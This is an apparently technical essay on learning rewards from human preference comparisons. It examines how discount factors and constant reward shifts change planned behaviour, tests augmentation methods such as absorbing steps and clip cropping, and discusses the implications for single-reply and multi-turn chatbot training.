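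Knox and colleagues illustrate the danger with the grid in which every step to the goal has a reward of −1. If a shift turns that reward into +1, the optimal policy is to avoid the goal forever. Raters who judge by partial return would give the same answers under both reward functions. A shift that makes every reward 0 is no better, because all policies then have the same return. For this reason, *Reward Centering* (2024) recommends subtracting the average reward in tasks that never end but warns against it in tasks with episodes.

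The problem also arose with human answers in the delivery study. In the first round, both clips in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the end of the task, so it seemed impossible to tell from the answers whether an extra move was good or bad. Any error in the penalty per move shifts the reward by a constant, and Knox and colleagues attribute the partial-return model's score of −12.7 to this ambiguity.

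Fixing the episode length doesn't remove the effect of constants that differ between states. Suppose "short" led to a third state with one compulsory step, so that both routes had two steps. A shift of −1 on every step would then cancel between the routes, but a shift of −1 on "finish" alone would still make the agent take "short" when γ_P is above 0.8.

### How practitioners have dealt with the constant

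Christiano and colleagues removed all episodes of variable length. When a simulated robot fell over, it received a penalty and the episode continued. The Atari agents got no signal when they lost a life or a game ended. The stated reason was that ending an episode when the robot falls gives the agent information about the task that didn't come from the raters. But Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths became common partly because learning with partial return works poorly without them.

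Others choose the sign of the rewards by hand. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) forces all rewards to be negative in a landing task, where ending the episode generally means success, so that the agent has no reason to delay. This works when the designer knows whether ending the episode is good, but that knowledge doesn't come from the comparisons.

A wrong sign can go unnoticed if researchers test on only one kind of task. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step has a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that assigns negative rewards everywhere does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

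Knox and colleagues also list three technical measures that determine the constant: normalising the rewards, limiting them to a fixed range, and penalising large values. They point out that the papers using these measures don't discuss how the measures affect which behaviour is best.

### Greedy choice and the subtraction test

An agent that acts greedily on the learned advantages still prefers "long" at −1 to "short" at −1.8, just as it prefers 0 to −0.8. Because it never adds up values from different states, its choices stay the same when a constant is added to every advantage in a state, even if the constant differs between states. Errors that change the order of the actions within a state can still change its choices.

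Planning can be made to agree with greedy choice by subtracting the largest learned value in each state from all the values in that state:

new reward(s, a) = learned value(s, a) − largest learned value in s

In the example with a shift of −1, this restores the rewards of −0.8, 0 and 0. The best action in every state now has a reward of 0, so by the theorem in the previous section, planning at any discount factor should produce the same choices as acting greedily, apart from ties.

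Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, each 3 or 5 cells high and 1 or 2 cells wide. In 60 of them, the best policy always ends the episode. In the other 30, each ordinary step gives a reward of +1 and the best policy is to keep moving forever. The researchers learned advantages from simulated regret-based preferences, subtracted each state's maximum, and found no difference in performance between planning and greedy choice.

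This confirms that the state maxima cause the disagreement between the two methods. It doesn't show that the resulting behaviour is good, since both methods make the same mistake if the learned values put a state's actions in the wrong order.

### Loops

Without the subtraction, the difference between planning and greedy choice depends on loops, which are segments that end in the state where they began. The shortest possible loop in the small task is the action "wait" from the previous section, which has an advantage of −0.18 for raters with γ = 0.9. The table shows what happens when a single constant is added to all the advantages:

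| Shift | "short" | "long" | "wait" | "finish" | Best policy when planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.8 | −1 | −1.18 | −1 | "long" if γ_P is below 0.8, "short" if it is above |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | "long" at any γ_P |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 | "long" if γ_P is below 0.6, waiting forever if it is above |

In the last row, waiting forever has become better than "long" followed by "finish". At γ_P = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.32/(1 − 0.9) = 3.2, while the alternative is worth only 0.95.

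Any shift between −0.8 and 0.18 is harmless here at every γ_P below 1. The upper limit is the loss from waiting once. For raters with γ = 0.99, that loss is only about 0.02, so even a small upward shift can keep an agent that plans far ahead waiting indefinitely.

Training choices that seem neutral can push the error past the limit. Suppose the learner stores one value per step, starts them all at 0 and uses plain gradient descent on undiscounted scores. Each answer then raises the values in one segment by as much in total as it lowers those in the other, so the average stays at 0. The four true advantages average −0.245, so a learner that recovers their differences ends up with every value 0.245 too high. "Wait" then gets a reward of 0.065, and the agent waits forever if γ_P is above about 0.86, which includes the raters' own discount factor of 0.9.

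If the agent doesn't discount at all, only the sign of the best loop's total reward determines whether it tries to end the episode. When some loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it for an unlimited return, so it avoids ending the episode. When every loop has a negative total, the agent's return would fall without limit if it continued forever, so it seeks an ending, even a bad one.

This bias can help or hurt. Knox and colleagues hypothesise that it predicts whether planning or greedy choice does better when the two differ:

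| Highest total of any loop under the learned values | Planning agent | If the truly best policy ends the episode | If the truly best policy never ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | avoids ending | greedy choice does at least as well | planning does at least as well |
| negative | seeks an ending | planning does at least as well | greedy choice does at least as well |

(The paper's own summary table has the two methods the other way round, but this contradicts its explanation and is presumably a misprint.)

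Planning can outperform acting greedily because nothing stops a greedy agent from looping. If the learned values rank the actions wrongly in just one state, a greedy agent may return to that state forever, whereas a planning agent will leave the loop if each pass reduces its total reward.

### The test in 1,080 runs

To test the hypothesis, Knox and colleagues learned advantages in 90 small grid worlds from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences. They used segments of one or two steps and simulated raters who either made errors or did not, for a total of 1,080 runs.

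Planning and greedy choice performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs in which they differed, 73 fitted the hypothesis. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1 on the scale used in the delivery study.

The fit is impressive, but the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones, so this was not an independent test. No grid had more than ten cells, and the outcomes of actions were never random. A larger share of runs may show a difference in larger tasks, where small errors can add up over many steps. For example, if the right route has 50 more steps than the wrong one and each extra step is undervalued by 0.02, the errors add up to 1 without discounting, which is enough to reverse a choice with an advantage of 0.8. At γ_P = 0.9, they add up to less than 0.2.

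Knox and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.999 for planning in every run, including the subtraction test, so their experiments don't measure how quickly the effect of loops weakens as discounting increases. They expect it to weaken, which agrees with the small task, where a shift of 0.5 traps the agent only when γ_P is above 0.6. The proof supports the claim that the best policy stays the same at every planning discount factor once each state's largest value is 0, but the experiments don't test this directly.

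A designer can compute the best loop under a learned reward function, but Knox and colleagues have not established what determines whether its total reward is positive or negative in a given run. They call the resulting bias for or against ending the episode arbitrary, and warn designers not to rely on the loop measure to predict what an agent will do.

### Why the subtraction is risky

The seemingly easy remedy of subtracting each state's maximum assumes that the learned values are advantages. If the raters judged by partial return, the values are ordinary rewards, and the differences between states contain information that the agent needs.

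Suppose patient raters with γ = 0.9 judge the small task by partial return, and the learner recovers the true rewards of 1 for "short", 0 for "long" and 2 for "finish". An agent that plans with γ_P = 0.9 correctly takes "long", which is worth 1.8. The subtraction changes the three rewards to 0, −1 and 0. The reward of 2 becomes 0 because "finish" is the only action in its state, so the agent now wrongly takes "short" at every value of γ_P.

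Greedy choice on the original rewards fails in the same way because "short" has the highest immediate reward. Planning without the subtraction has the advantage here that it can work under either account of how people judge, if the constant is right and, for partial return, the planning discount factor is suitable.

Researchers can rarely be sure which model of preference applies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe both models as commonly used, and the participants in the delivery study fell somewhere between them. Knox and colleagues therefore advise against the subtraction in practice. They consider it defensible only for someone highly confident that the raters judged by regret, who could simply act greedily on the learned advantages instead. They prefer to add comparisons that include steps in the absorbing state, which doesn't require a firm commitment to either model.

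## What can adding data repair?

Comparisons between segments of equal length can leave both the discount factor and the constant in the learned rewards undetermined. More answers to the same questions would not determine either one, so any added data must contain information that the existing comparisons lack. Researchers also add data to reduce the number of human answers they need, and some of these additions give the learner false information about the discount factor.

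### Supplying the discount factor

If raters judge one-step segments by partial return, their preferences contain no information about γ. In the slides for their later paper, Knox and colleagues ask whether the rater's discount factor can still guide the choice of discount factor for planning, and answer "Not without dataset augmentation".

Adding a matching discount factor to the comparisons would be enough. Knox and colleagues (2022) write that the learner would need to receive both. In the small task, the discount factor would determine the choice between "long" and "short".

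With the extra number, the engineer knows which discount factor to plan with, but the reward function still isn't safe to use with other discount factors. To get one that is, the engineer could plan once with the supplied discount factor, compute the optimal advantages and pass these on as the reward function. The advantages would no longer be valid if the task's transitions changed.

Software may set the two discount factors separately. In imitation, an open-source library for learning rewards from comparisons and demonstrations, the learning discount factor is a setting of the preference model and defaults to 1. The user supplies the reinforcement learning algorithm as a separate object with its own settings.

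Even with the correct discount factor, an agent can choose wrongly if the constant added to every reward is wrong. Rewards of 0 for "short", −1 for "long" and 1 for "finish" fit one-step comparisons as well as the true rewards of 1, 0 and 2 do. With these shifted rewards and γ_P = 0.9, "long" is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 and "short" is worth 0, so the patient raters' agent takes "short".

### Steps after the end

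To determine the constant, Knox and colleagues set the reward for steps in the absorbing state to 0 and include those steps in the comparisons. A three-step segment can then contain two real steps, the second of which ends the episode, and one idle step in the absorbing state. Steps that raters prefer to idling get positive rewards, and steps that they like less than idling get negative ones.

Suppose patient raters judge the small task by regret, and one-step comparisons have already shown that "short" is 0.8 below "long" and "finish". The learned values are then −0.8 + c, c and c, with an unknown shift c. Now add a comparison between "long" followed by "finish" and "short" followed by an idle step. The first clip has two real steps and the second has one, so c no longer cancels:

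difference in score = (c + c) − (−0.8 + c + 0) = 0.8 + c

The raters' actual log-odds are 0.8, so 69% choose the first clip, and only c = 0 matches this rate. With c = −1, which would make an agent with γ_P = 0.9 take "short", the predicted rate is 45%. About 30 answers give an 80% chance of distinguishing c = 0 from c = −1 at the 5% significance level.

Smaller shifts take far more data to detect. Detecting a shift of 0.18, the limit above which the action "wait" can trap the agent, takes about 1,200 answers. For raters with γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.02, and detecting a shift of that size takes roughly 100,000. Pairs whose clips differ more in real length are more informative. If one clip has k more real steps than the other, a shift of c changes the log-odds by kc, so the number of answers needed falls roughly as 1/k².

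The method works whether raters judge by regret or by partial return. If they judge by regret, a best action and an idle step both have zero regret, so raters split evenly between them and the learner gives the best action a value near 0. If they judge by partial return, 88% of raters prefer "finish" to an idle step, and the learned reward for "finish" stays at 2.

However, a fixed zero is not enough if raters judge by partial return and never make mistakes. In one-step comparisons, they would always prefer "finish" to "short" and "short" to "long", and would split evenly between "long" and idling. Rewards of 1 for "short", 0 for "long" and 2 for "finish" fit these answers, but so do rewards of 1, 0 and 1.05. With γ_P = 0.9, the agent takes "long" under the first set and "short" under the second. Knox and colleagues construct a similar counterexample and note that it still holds when segments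 run past the end of the task.

### Tests in grid worlds

For their later paper, Knox and colleagues learned advantages from simulated regret-based preferences in 30 random grid worlds. They drew three-step segments by choosing a start state and three actions at random. In one condition they kept segments that ended early, and in the other they replaced them. Keeping the early-ending segments moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0 at every dataset size (p < 10⁻⁷). These maximums moved closer still as the dataset grew but did not reach 0.

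The p-values overstate the strength of this result. With simulated raters who sometimes err, they fall below 10⁻⁵⁷, which is impossible in this kind of test with only 30 observations. The test must therefore have counted each state as a separate observation, but states in the same grid are not independent because they share one learned function.

Knox and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the absorbing steps affect behaviour. According to the main text, the steps greatly affect an agent that plans with the learned advantages as rewards, but do not noticeably affect greedy choice. According to the caption of the results plot, the steps significantly improve greedy choice at every dataset size except the smallest, 300 preferences, and barely change planning.

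The main text is very probably right, and the caption presumably swaps the two methods, in which case its p-values (below 0.0007) belong to planning. In the appendix, Knox and colleagues describe a companion plot for raters who make errors, in which planning does poorly without absorbing steps and the other three combinations are closer together. The published paper also lists among its contributions that treating the learned function as a reward works in tasks of variable length only when absorbing steps are added to the data. Finally, adding a constant to every value cannot change a greedy choice.

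In a separate test in the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues trained each preference model on answers it had generated itself in 100 grid worlds. They chose a learning rate for each condition separately so that poor tuning would not explain the result. The partial-return model did worse without early endings, while the regret model showed no sensitivity to them.

Another experiment in that paper may show the same effect indirectly. Knox and colleagues varied the segment length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 grid worlds. Longer segments clearly improved learning with partial return when the simulated raters made no errors, and improved it somewhat when they did. With regret, segment length made little or no difference. A longer random walk is more likely to reach a terminal state, so some of the improvement may come from the additional absorbing steps. The experiment doesn't separate this from the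 other effects of length.

### Tests with human answers

The strongest evidence comes from the second round of the delivery study, which added 375 preferences. In some of the new pairs only one clip reached an end, and in the others both did, but at different times.

To build the second kind, Knox and colleagues took a three-step clip that finished the task on its last move. They cut one or two steps from the beginning and added the same number of idle steps at the end. On plain road, each move before the last costs 1 and arriving brings 50:

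| Clip | True partial return | Partial return if every real step is worth 2 more |
|---|---|---|
| Three moves | −1 − 1 + 50 = 48 | 1 + 1 + 52 = 54 |
| Two moves, one idle step | −1 + 50 + 0 = 49 | 1 + 52 + 0 = 53 |
| One move, two idle steps | 50 + 0 + 0 = 50 | 52 + 0 + 0 = 52 |

The clip with the fewest moves is best under the true rewards, while the clip with the most is best under the shifted rewards, so the answers can distinguish the two sets of rewards.

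To check that the pairs with early endings caused the partial-return model's improvement after the second round, Knox and colleagues removed only those pairs. Both models then scored the same as they had on the first round alone, −12.7 for partial return and 0.999 for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later included early endings in 72 of the 500 pairs their participants compared, citing the earlier finding that partial return needs them in this task.

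Standard tools can make such pairs hard to obtain. The random sampler in the imitation library cuts fixed-length fragments from within a single episode and discards episodes shorter than the fragment. According to its documentation, steps near the beginning and end of an episode appear less often. For example, a 100-step episode contains 76 different 25-step fragments. A step in the middle appears in 25 of them, but the final step appears in only one.

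### What the fixed zero assumes

Setting the reward of idle steps to 0 adds a judgment that doesn't come from the comparisons. Knox and colleagues point out that people may not see the time after an episode as worthless, since finishing might free the agent for other useful work.

This is less of a problem than it seems if the other work has the same value at every step. Suppose raters who judge by partial return value each idle step at b. Setting the reward for that step to 0 lowers all the other learned rewards by b. Every policy's return then falls by b/(1 − γ_P), so their ranking stays the same. With b = 0.95, the learned rewards in the small task are 0.05, −0.95 and 1.05. An agent with γ_P = 0.9 takes "short", which gets it to the next job one step sooner. A patient rater who really values the next job that highly would also prefer "short".

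Problems arise if raters react to the idle steps for some other reason. Suppose they dislike watching a frozen picture and judge each idle step as worth −1. The learner then gives "short", "long" and "finish" rewards of 2, 1 and 3. If "wait" has a true reward of 0, its learned reward is 1. At γ_P = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10 and "long" followed by "finish" is worth only 3.7, so the agent never finishes the task.

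Knox and colleagues warn that even when the assumption is correct, absorbing steps often don't remove all of the arbitrary bias for or against ending an episode. They find that planning with the learned function then does worse than greedy choice, but not catastrophically.

### Other ways to set the constant

The usual alternatives set the constant without asking raters more questions. The table compares them for patient raters who judge the small task by partial return. It assumes that "short", "long" and "finish" are equally common in the data.

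| Method | What counts as 0 | Rewards for "short", "long", "finish" | Choice at γ_P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing steps | time after the end | 1, 0, 2 | long |
| Normalising to a mean of 0 | the average step in the data | 0, −1, 1 | short |
| Limiting rewards with tanh | the middle of the allowed range | about 0, −1, 1 | short |
| Light L2 penalty on the rewards | the average step in the data | about 0, −1, 1 | short |
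| Fixed length of two steps | anything, since the constant cancels | 1 + c, c, 2 + c | long |

Normalising subtracts the average learned reward, so it assumes that an average step is worth the same as time after the end. The result also depends on which steps are in the data. If these raters judged by regret instead, the average would be 0 in data from an agent that always takes "long", and normalising would change nothing. If the agent always took "short", the average would be −0.8, and subtracting it would raise every value by 0.8. "Wait" would then be worth 0.62 per step, enough to keep a far-sighted agent waiting forever.

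The tanh function limits each reward to between −1 and 1. The true rewards in the table span 2 units, so only one shift fits them within that range. Under regret the values span only 0.8, so any shift between −0.2 and 1 would fit. The limit then leaves the constant largely undetermined, and details such as the neural network's starting values determine it.

An L2 penalty adds the squares of the learned rewards to the loss. If the differences between rewards are fixed, the sum of squares is smallest when the rewards average 0, so a light penalty leads to the same constant as normalising. A heavier penalty also shrinks the differences, as if the raters were less consistent than they are.

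If episodes have a fixed length, an idle step has to follow "short", and the learner also estimates that step's reward. The shift cancels only if the comparisons include the idle step, because otherwise the step's learned reward could be anything. Knox and colleagues see their method as a special case in which every episode has infinite length. They advise researchers who impose a fixed length in other ways to explain how it biases the set of optimal policies.

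### Swapping the order of a pair

The simplest augmentation is to store every comparison twice, the second time with the clips and the label reversed. Knox and colleagues do this in both papers to provide more training data and to keep the learner from picking up effects of the clips' order.

Adding a copy of each comparison with the two clips swapped gives no new information when each clip has its own score, as in all the models here. The logistic formula gives the same probability to "A preferred to B" whether A comes first or second. Each copy therefore adds the same loss as its original, for any reward function and any γ, and the best fit does not change. Swapping can help a model that reads both clips together and might learn to favour the first one. In a significance test, 1,000 answers stored twice should still count as 1,000.

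### Cropping clips in time

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) creates new pairs by cutting pieces out of clips that raters have already compared. For each pair of 60-step clips, it picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps. It cuts a piece of that length from each clip, choosing the starting points separately, and keeps the original label. The idea is that a person would probably still prefer the same clip if it were slightly shifted or shortened.

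A very small case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose raters with γ = 1 judge by partial return, and 73% prefer "long" followed by "finish" to "short" followed by an idle step. Cropping each clip to one step gives four possible pairs:

| Kept from the first clip | Kept from the second clip | Share for the first clip, copied | Share if raters judged the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | "short" | 73% | 27% |
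| "long" | idle step | 73% | 50% |
| "finish" | "short" | 73% | 73% |
| "finish" | idle step | 73% | 88% |

In the first row, the crop reverses the true preference. A learner trained only on the copied labels fits them all exactly with a reward of 1 for "long" and "finish" and 0 for "short" and idling. With these rewards, the agent takes "long" at every planning discount factor. This apparent improvement happens because the copied label credits "long" with the reward that comes after it.

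The same mechanism penalises good steps that follow a bad choice. Impatient raters with γ = 0.25 choose the route through "long" only 38% of the time, so the learner gives both "long" and "finish" a reward of −0.5. The agent correctly takes "short" from the start state. But if it started in the middle state and could stop there for a reward of 0, it would stop, even though "finish" immediately gives a true reward of 2.

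Park and colleagues crop much less than this, but mild cropping can still produce misleading labels when rewards are rare. Suppose one 60-step clip has a single reward of 2 at its last step, and another has a single reward of 1 in the middle. With their settings, the crop of the first clip includes the last step only about 10% of the time, while the crop of the second always includes the middle. In the other 90% of cases, the piece labelled as preferred has a return of 0 and the other has a return of 1.

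### What discounting adds to the problem

With discounting, cropping clips can reverse a preference even if it removes only steps with zero reward. Cutting k such steps from the front of a clip moves every remaining reward k steps earlier, which divides the clip's score by γᵏ. Because each clip's crop has its own starting point, the two scores can change by different factors.

Suppose raters discount with γ = 0.9. One clip has a reward of 2 after 16 steps, for a discounted value of 0.37, and the other has a reward of 1 after 10 steps, for a value of 0.35. Raters slightly prefer the first. If the crop removes ten steps from the front of the second clip and none from the front of the first, the second clip's value rises to 1 and 65% of raters would prefer it. At γ = 1, this crop would not change either clip's value.

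Cutting the same number of steps from both clips avoids this reversal but still distorts an estimate of γ. The earlier delay test estimates γ by dividing patient raters' log-odds with the extra step "enter" (0.72) by their log-odds without it (0.8). If a crop removes "enter" and the cropped pair keeps the original label, the log-odds are 0.72 in both cases. The ratio is then 1, so the estimate of γ is 1 however impatient the raters are.

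Cropping doesn't determine the constant either. Park and colleagues always cut both pieces to the same length because their preference model adds up rewards over time. They limit the learned rewards with a tanh function.

The method still worked well in Park and colleagues' tests. On a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a window, it needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the earlier algorithm it builds on, needed 2,500. In a walking task with 100 comparisons, cropping helped both with and without the method's other main component. Performance dropped slightly when the range of crop lengths was very wide.

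These tests could not reveal a problem with discounting, because a script generated the preferences from the true reward and the preference model used undiscounted sums. The agent planned with γ = 0.99. The results support cropping as a way to reduce the number of answers needed when raters don't care about timing within a clip, but provide no evidence about impatient raters.

### Labels from the learned model

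The other main component of *SURF* labels new pairs with the current reward model. *SURF* uses these labels only if the model's confidence is at least 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task. *LEASE* (2024) also generates labels from a learned reward model and filters them. In its tests, unfiltered labels contained substantial errors and made the reward model less accurate than one trained on a smaller, unaugmented dataset.

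Filtering removes uncertain labels, but it can't correct an error that all the labels share, such as one that arises because the reward model uses the wrong γ. With segments of equal length, a wrong constant doesn't affect the labels, so they can't be used to detect it. The labels in *SURF* are also all-or-nothing, so a pair on which the model predicts 99% of raters would agree gets the same label as one on which it predicts all would agree. This distorts the error rates from which a learner could have estimated γ.

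### Newer methods

Most newer methods try to show the learner which part of a clip or text matters. *PRIMT* (2025) uses a language model to identify the steps that explain a preference and to write variants of the preferred clip with those steps edited. The reward model then learns to attribute the preference to the edited steps.

This addresses a gap, but the choice of steps also affects how the learned function depends on γ_P. Suppose raters prefer "long" followed by "finish". If the language model picks "finish" as the reason, the credit goes to the step that brings the reward, and the agent has to plan ahead to collect it. If it picks "long", the credit goes to the decision, as it would with an advantage, and even an agent with γ_P = 0 chooses correctly. The rater's answer doesn't determine which step the language model should pick.

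*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adds reasons to the comparisons. One set of experiments uses 1,000 synthetic pairs of four-step segments per task, and another uses 500 pairs of 64-step segments. In every pair, the robot handles a larger cube in the preferred segment than in the other. A reason such as the cube's size identifies what matters but not when, and because the segments in each pair are equally long, the comparisons can't determine a constant added to the reward. A reason about timing, such as "it got there sooner", could provide some information about the rater's patience.

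Two methods for language models expand the data without adding any information about time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite responses to be better or worse in one important respect, making the dataset about 3.5 times as large. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates artificial pairs from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. It fits the difference between two scores, one for each text, so its loss contains neither γ nor the constant, however many pairs it creates.

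### Asking raters again

Cropped clips could help determine γ if raters judged them afresh. In the delay test with "enter", adding one empty step in front of both clips changes the share of patient raters who choose "long" by less than two percentage points. Researchers would need about 11,300 answers to each question to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. With ten empty steps, the share falls from 69% to 57%, and about 250 answers to each question would be enough.

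The same clips could also help with the constant if the crops had different real lengths and idle steps padded the shorter ones. Both uses require new human answers, but Park and colleagues wanted to reduce how many were needed.

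## What does this mean for training language models?

In a conversation with a chatbot, the state is everything written up to and including the user's latest message. The action is the chatbot's whole reply. The user then either writes again, which leads to the next state, or leaves, which ends the episode. Raters usually compare two replies to the same message, so each comparison pairs two one-step segments that start in the same state.

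The small task can be restated as a conversation in which a user asks why a program crashes but doesn't include the error message. "Answer now", like "short", has a reward of 1 and ends the conversation with a guess. "Ask first", like "long", has a reward of 0, but it requests the error message and allows a "full answer" with a reward of 2 in the next turn. At γ = 0.9, asking first is better, and the optimal advantages are −0.8 for "answer now" and 0 for the other two replies.

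### One reply at a time

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. OpenAI used the logistic formula to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. It then trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning. In each episode, InstructGPT received one prompt and wrote one reply, and the episode ended after the reward model scored the reply.

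Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to a planning discount factor of 0 across turns. Whatever a reply makes possible later then has no weight. An agent trained this way on the true rewards of the example answers now, because 1 is more than 0. (The training formula for InstructGPT does contain a γ, but it is the weight on ordinary pretraining text.)

Knox and colleagues find the same treatment in DeepMind's Sparrow, Meta's Llama 2 and early work at Anthropic. They call the decision unexplained, since these systems hold multi-turn conversations. This treatment is still common. *DIAL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as generally limited to single replies, and *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) trains voice assistants on pairs of single replies, given the conversation so far.

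A different discount factor applies within a reply. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and InstructGPT's training algorithm treats each token as an action. In their preprint, Knox and colleagues call this a common source of confusion. The user does nothing while the chatbot writes, and the reward is 0 until the last token, when the reward model scores the reply. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the score of a 200-token reply counts for 14% of its full value at the first token, compared with 61% for a 50-token reply. This would favour short replies whenever scores are positive. Setting the token-level factor to 1 removes that effect but leaves the factor between turns at 0.

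The same distinction limits a result about Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that DPO can learn the best policy for any reward spread over the tokens, provided that both texts in a pair start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Two complete replies to one prompt meet this condition if the task is to write a single reply, but not if the task is the whole conversation.

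### Reading the reward model as an advantage

Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge replies by regret. If they do, the reward model approximates A*, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct without any discount factor. In the example, most raters with γ = 0.9 prefer "ask first" if they judge by regret, so training produces a chatbot that asks. If they judge by partial return, most prefer "answer now", and the same training procedure produces a chatbot that guesses.

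Nothing in the code has to change. On one of their own slides, Knox and colleagues raise the objection "So what? The algorithm is the same," and answer that the two readings lead to different algorithms once training goes beyond single replies.

One such case is a comparison of excerpts with several replies each. If an engineer scores them by partial return and keeps γ = 0, the score for three replies is r₀ + 0 × r₁ + 0 × r₂, so only the first reply counts. If the engineer uses regret instead, the learner can add up the advantages of all the replies and still choose greedily afterwards.

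The other case is learning a true reward function to plan across turns. An engineer might want one because it could generalise better if users start to behave differently, or because the chatbot could learn from the long-term outcomes of its own conversations. Under partial return, the engineer still has to choose γ, and single-reply comparisons don't help. Under regret, the comparisons contain information about the future, but Knox and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly computing regret for a language model would be hard.

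### Do raters look past the reply?

The slides label the regret interpretation "Our hypothesis". The delivery study supports it for short clips of driving judged by people who had practised the task, whereas raters of chatbot replies have to predict what a stranger will write next.

The success of one-reply training is weak evidence that reward models approximate A*. One would also expect it to succeed if most requests need only one good reply, because a discount factor of 0 then does little harm.

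Raters seem to find long-run consequences hard to judge. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI at first had raters mark replies as "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The label concerned effects outside the conversation, which are harder to foresee than the user's next message.

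In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) apply the same doubt to conversations. They argue that users usually want a direct answer, but that a chatbot that lacks information may do better to ask for details. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot then uses the response.

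They also ran an experiment that bears on the question, although language models played every part. One model acted as a teacher and another as a student, and a large model supplied the preferences. The researchers trained teachers on three kinds of comparison:

- two single replies, with the judge told to consider their effect on the whole conversation
- two single replies, with the judge shown how each conversation continued to its end
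- two whole conversations

When the teachers were trained with learned reward models, a separate judge preferred the one trained on whole conversations to the one trained on foresight 60% of the time, and to the one trained on played-out continuations 59% of the time. These margins are modest, since the standard deviation across training runs was five to six percentage points. With a larger teacher model and a stronger judge, the preference for whole conversations over foresight rose to 82%.

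The judge's lack of foresight doesn't seem to explain the gap. If it did, showing the judge the continuations should have helped, but the teachers trained on the two kinds of single-reply comparison did about equally well (51.5% to 48.5%). Lang and colleagues suggest two other causes. The continuations came from the untrained teacher, so the judgments became outdated as the teacher improved. And single-reply comparisons only rank replies at the same point in a conversation, so they don't show how one conversational path compares with another.

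It is harder to find out how human raters judge. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows an early Anthropic interface in which raters review the conversation so far before they rate the replies, but don't see what happens afterward. Lambert adds that companies rarely publish their instructions to raters. OpenAI released the InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, though he recovered a copy. Outsiders therefore can't usually check whether companies ask raters to think about later turns. A direct test would compare how people choose between "answer now" and "ask first" when they see only the replies with how people choose when they read the finished conversations.

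### A constant for every prompt

Even if raters judge perfectly by regret, their answers don't fully determine the reward function. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt x, so adding any constant f(x) to the rewards of all replies to x leaves the comparisons unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by such constants lead to the same best chatbot in the one-reply problem. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, the best chatbot gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. Adding f(x) to r multiplies these values by the same factor for every reply to x, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

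So the constant is harmless in one-reply training. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses this in its proofs, which assume only that the learner can represent some version of the true reward function, shifted by a fixed amount for each prompt.

The constant matters when the agent plans across turns. Suppose the reward model has the right advantages for the first message, but its scores for the follow-up message are all 1 too low. The agent then wrongly answers immediately if γ is above 0.8, as in the small task with a reward of −1 for "finish", while a greedy agent still asks first. In long conversations, much smaller constants are enough to cause such mistakes because the errors add up over the turns.

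InstructGPT's developers shifted all scores by a single number so that replies written by their raters scored 0 on average. This fixes one constant for the whole model but not a separate one for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that made the average score 0 for every prompt, which can also mislead a planner. Suppose "answer now" has an advantage of 0 and "ask first" has an advantage of −0.8, so asking is worse. Centring changes these scores to 0.4 and −0.4. If half of the replies to the follow-up message are good (0) and half are terrible (−4), centring changes their scores to 2 and −2. Asking first and then replying well is now worth −0.4 + 2γ, so the agent asks needlessly whenever γ is above 0.4. Centring makes the agent seek out messages that chatbots usually answer badly, because good replies to those messages get high scores.

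DPO sets the constant in a better way. It defines the reward of a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π is the trained chatbot and π_ref the reference model. Because the probabilities of all replies must add up to 1, this picks exactly one reward function from each class. To get there from any other member, one subtracts β log Σ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β), which is the best value the chatbot can achieve on that prompt after the penalty. Every prompt is then worth 0. By the argument given earlier for contrastive preference learning, an agent that planned across turns with this reward and kept the penalty would end up with the same chatbot at every discount factor. A separately trained reward model offers no such protection.

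### Training on whole conversations

Comparing whole conversations can determine the constants that comparing single replies cannot. "Ask first" followed by "full answer" contains one more reply than "answer now", so the constants don't cancel. The same is true of comparisons that include steps after the end of an episode. Raters also don't have to imagine how the conversation would continue.

Lang and colleagues train on such comparisons. Their main method learns the probability that a judge prefers one finished conversation to another, without using a reward function, and searches for a chatbot that no other chatbot beats on average. The judge's preference already reflects how patient the judge is. In a second environment, where the agent sells a car, this method achieved an average price score of 58.6 from recorded preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself achieved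 58.4, and a reward model fitted to the preferences achieved 53.2.

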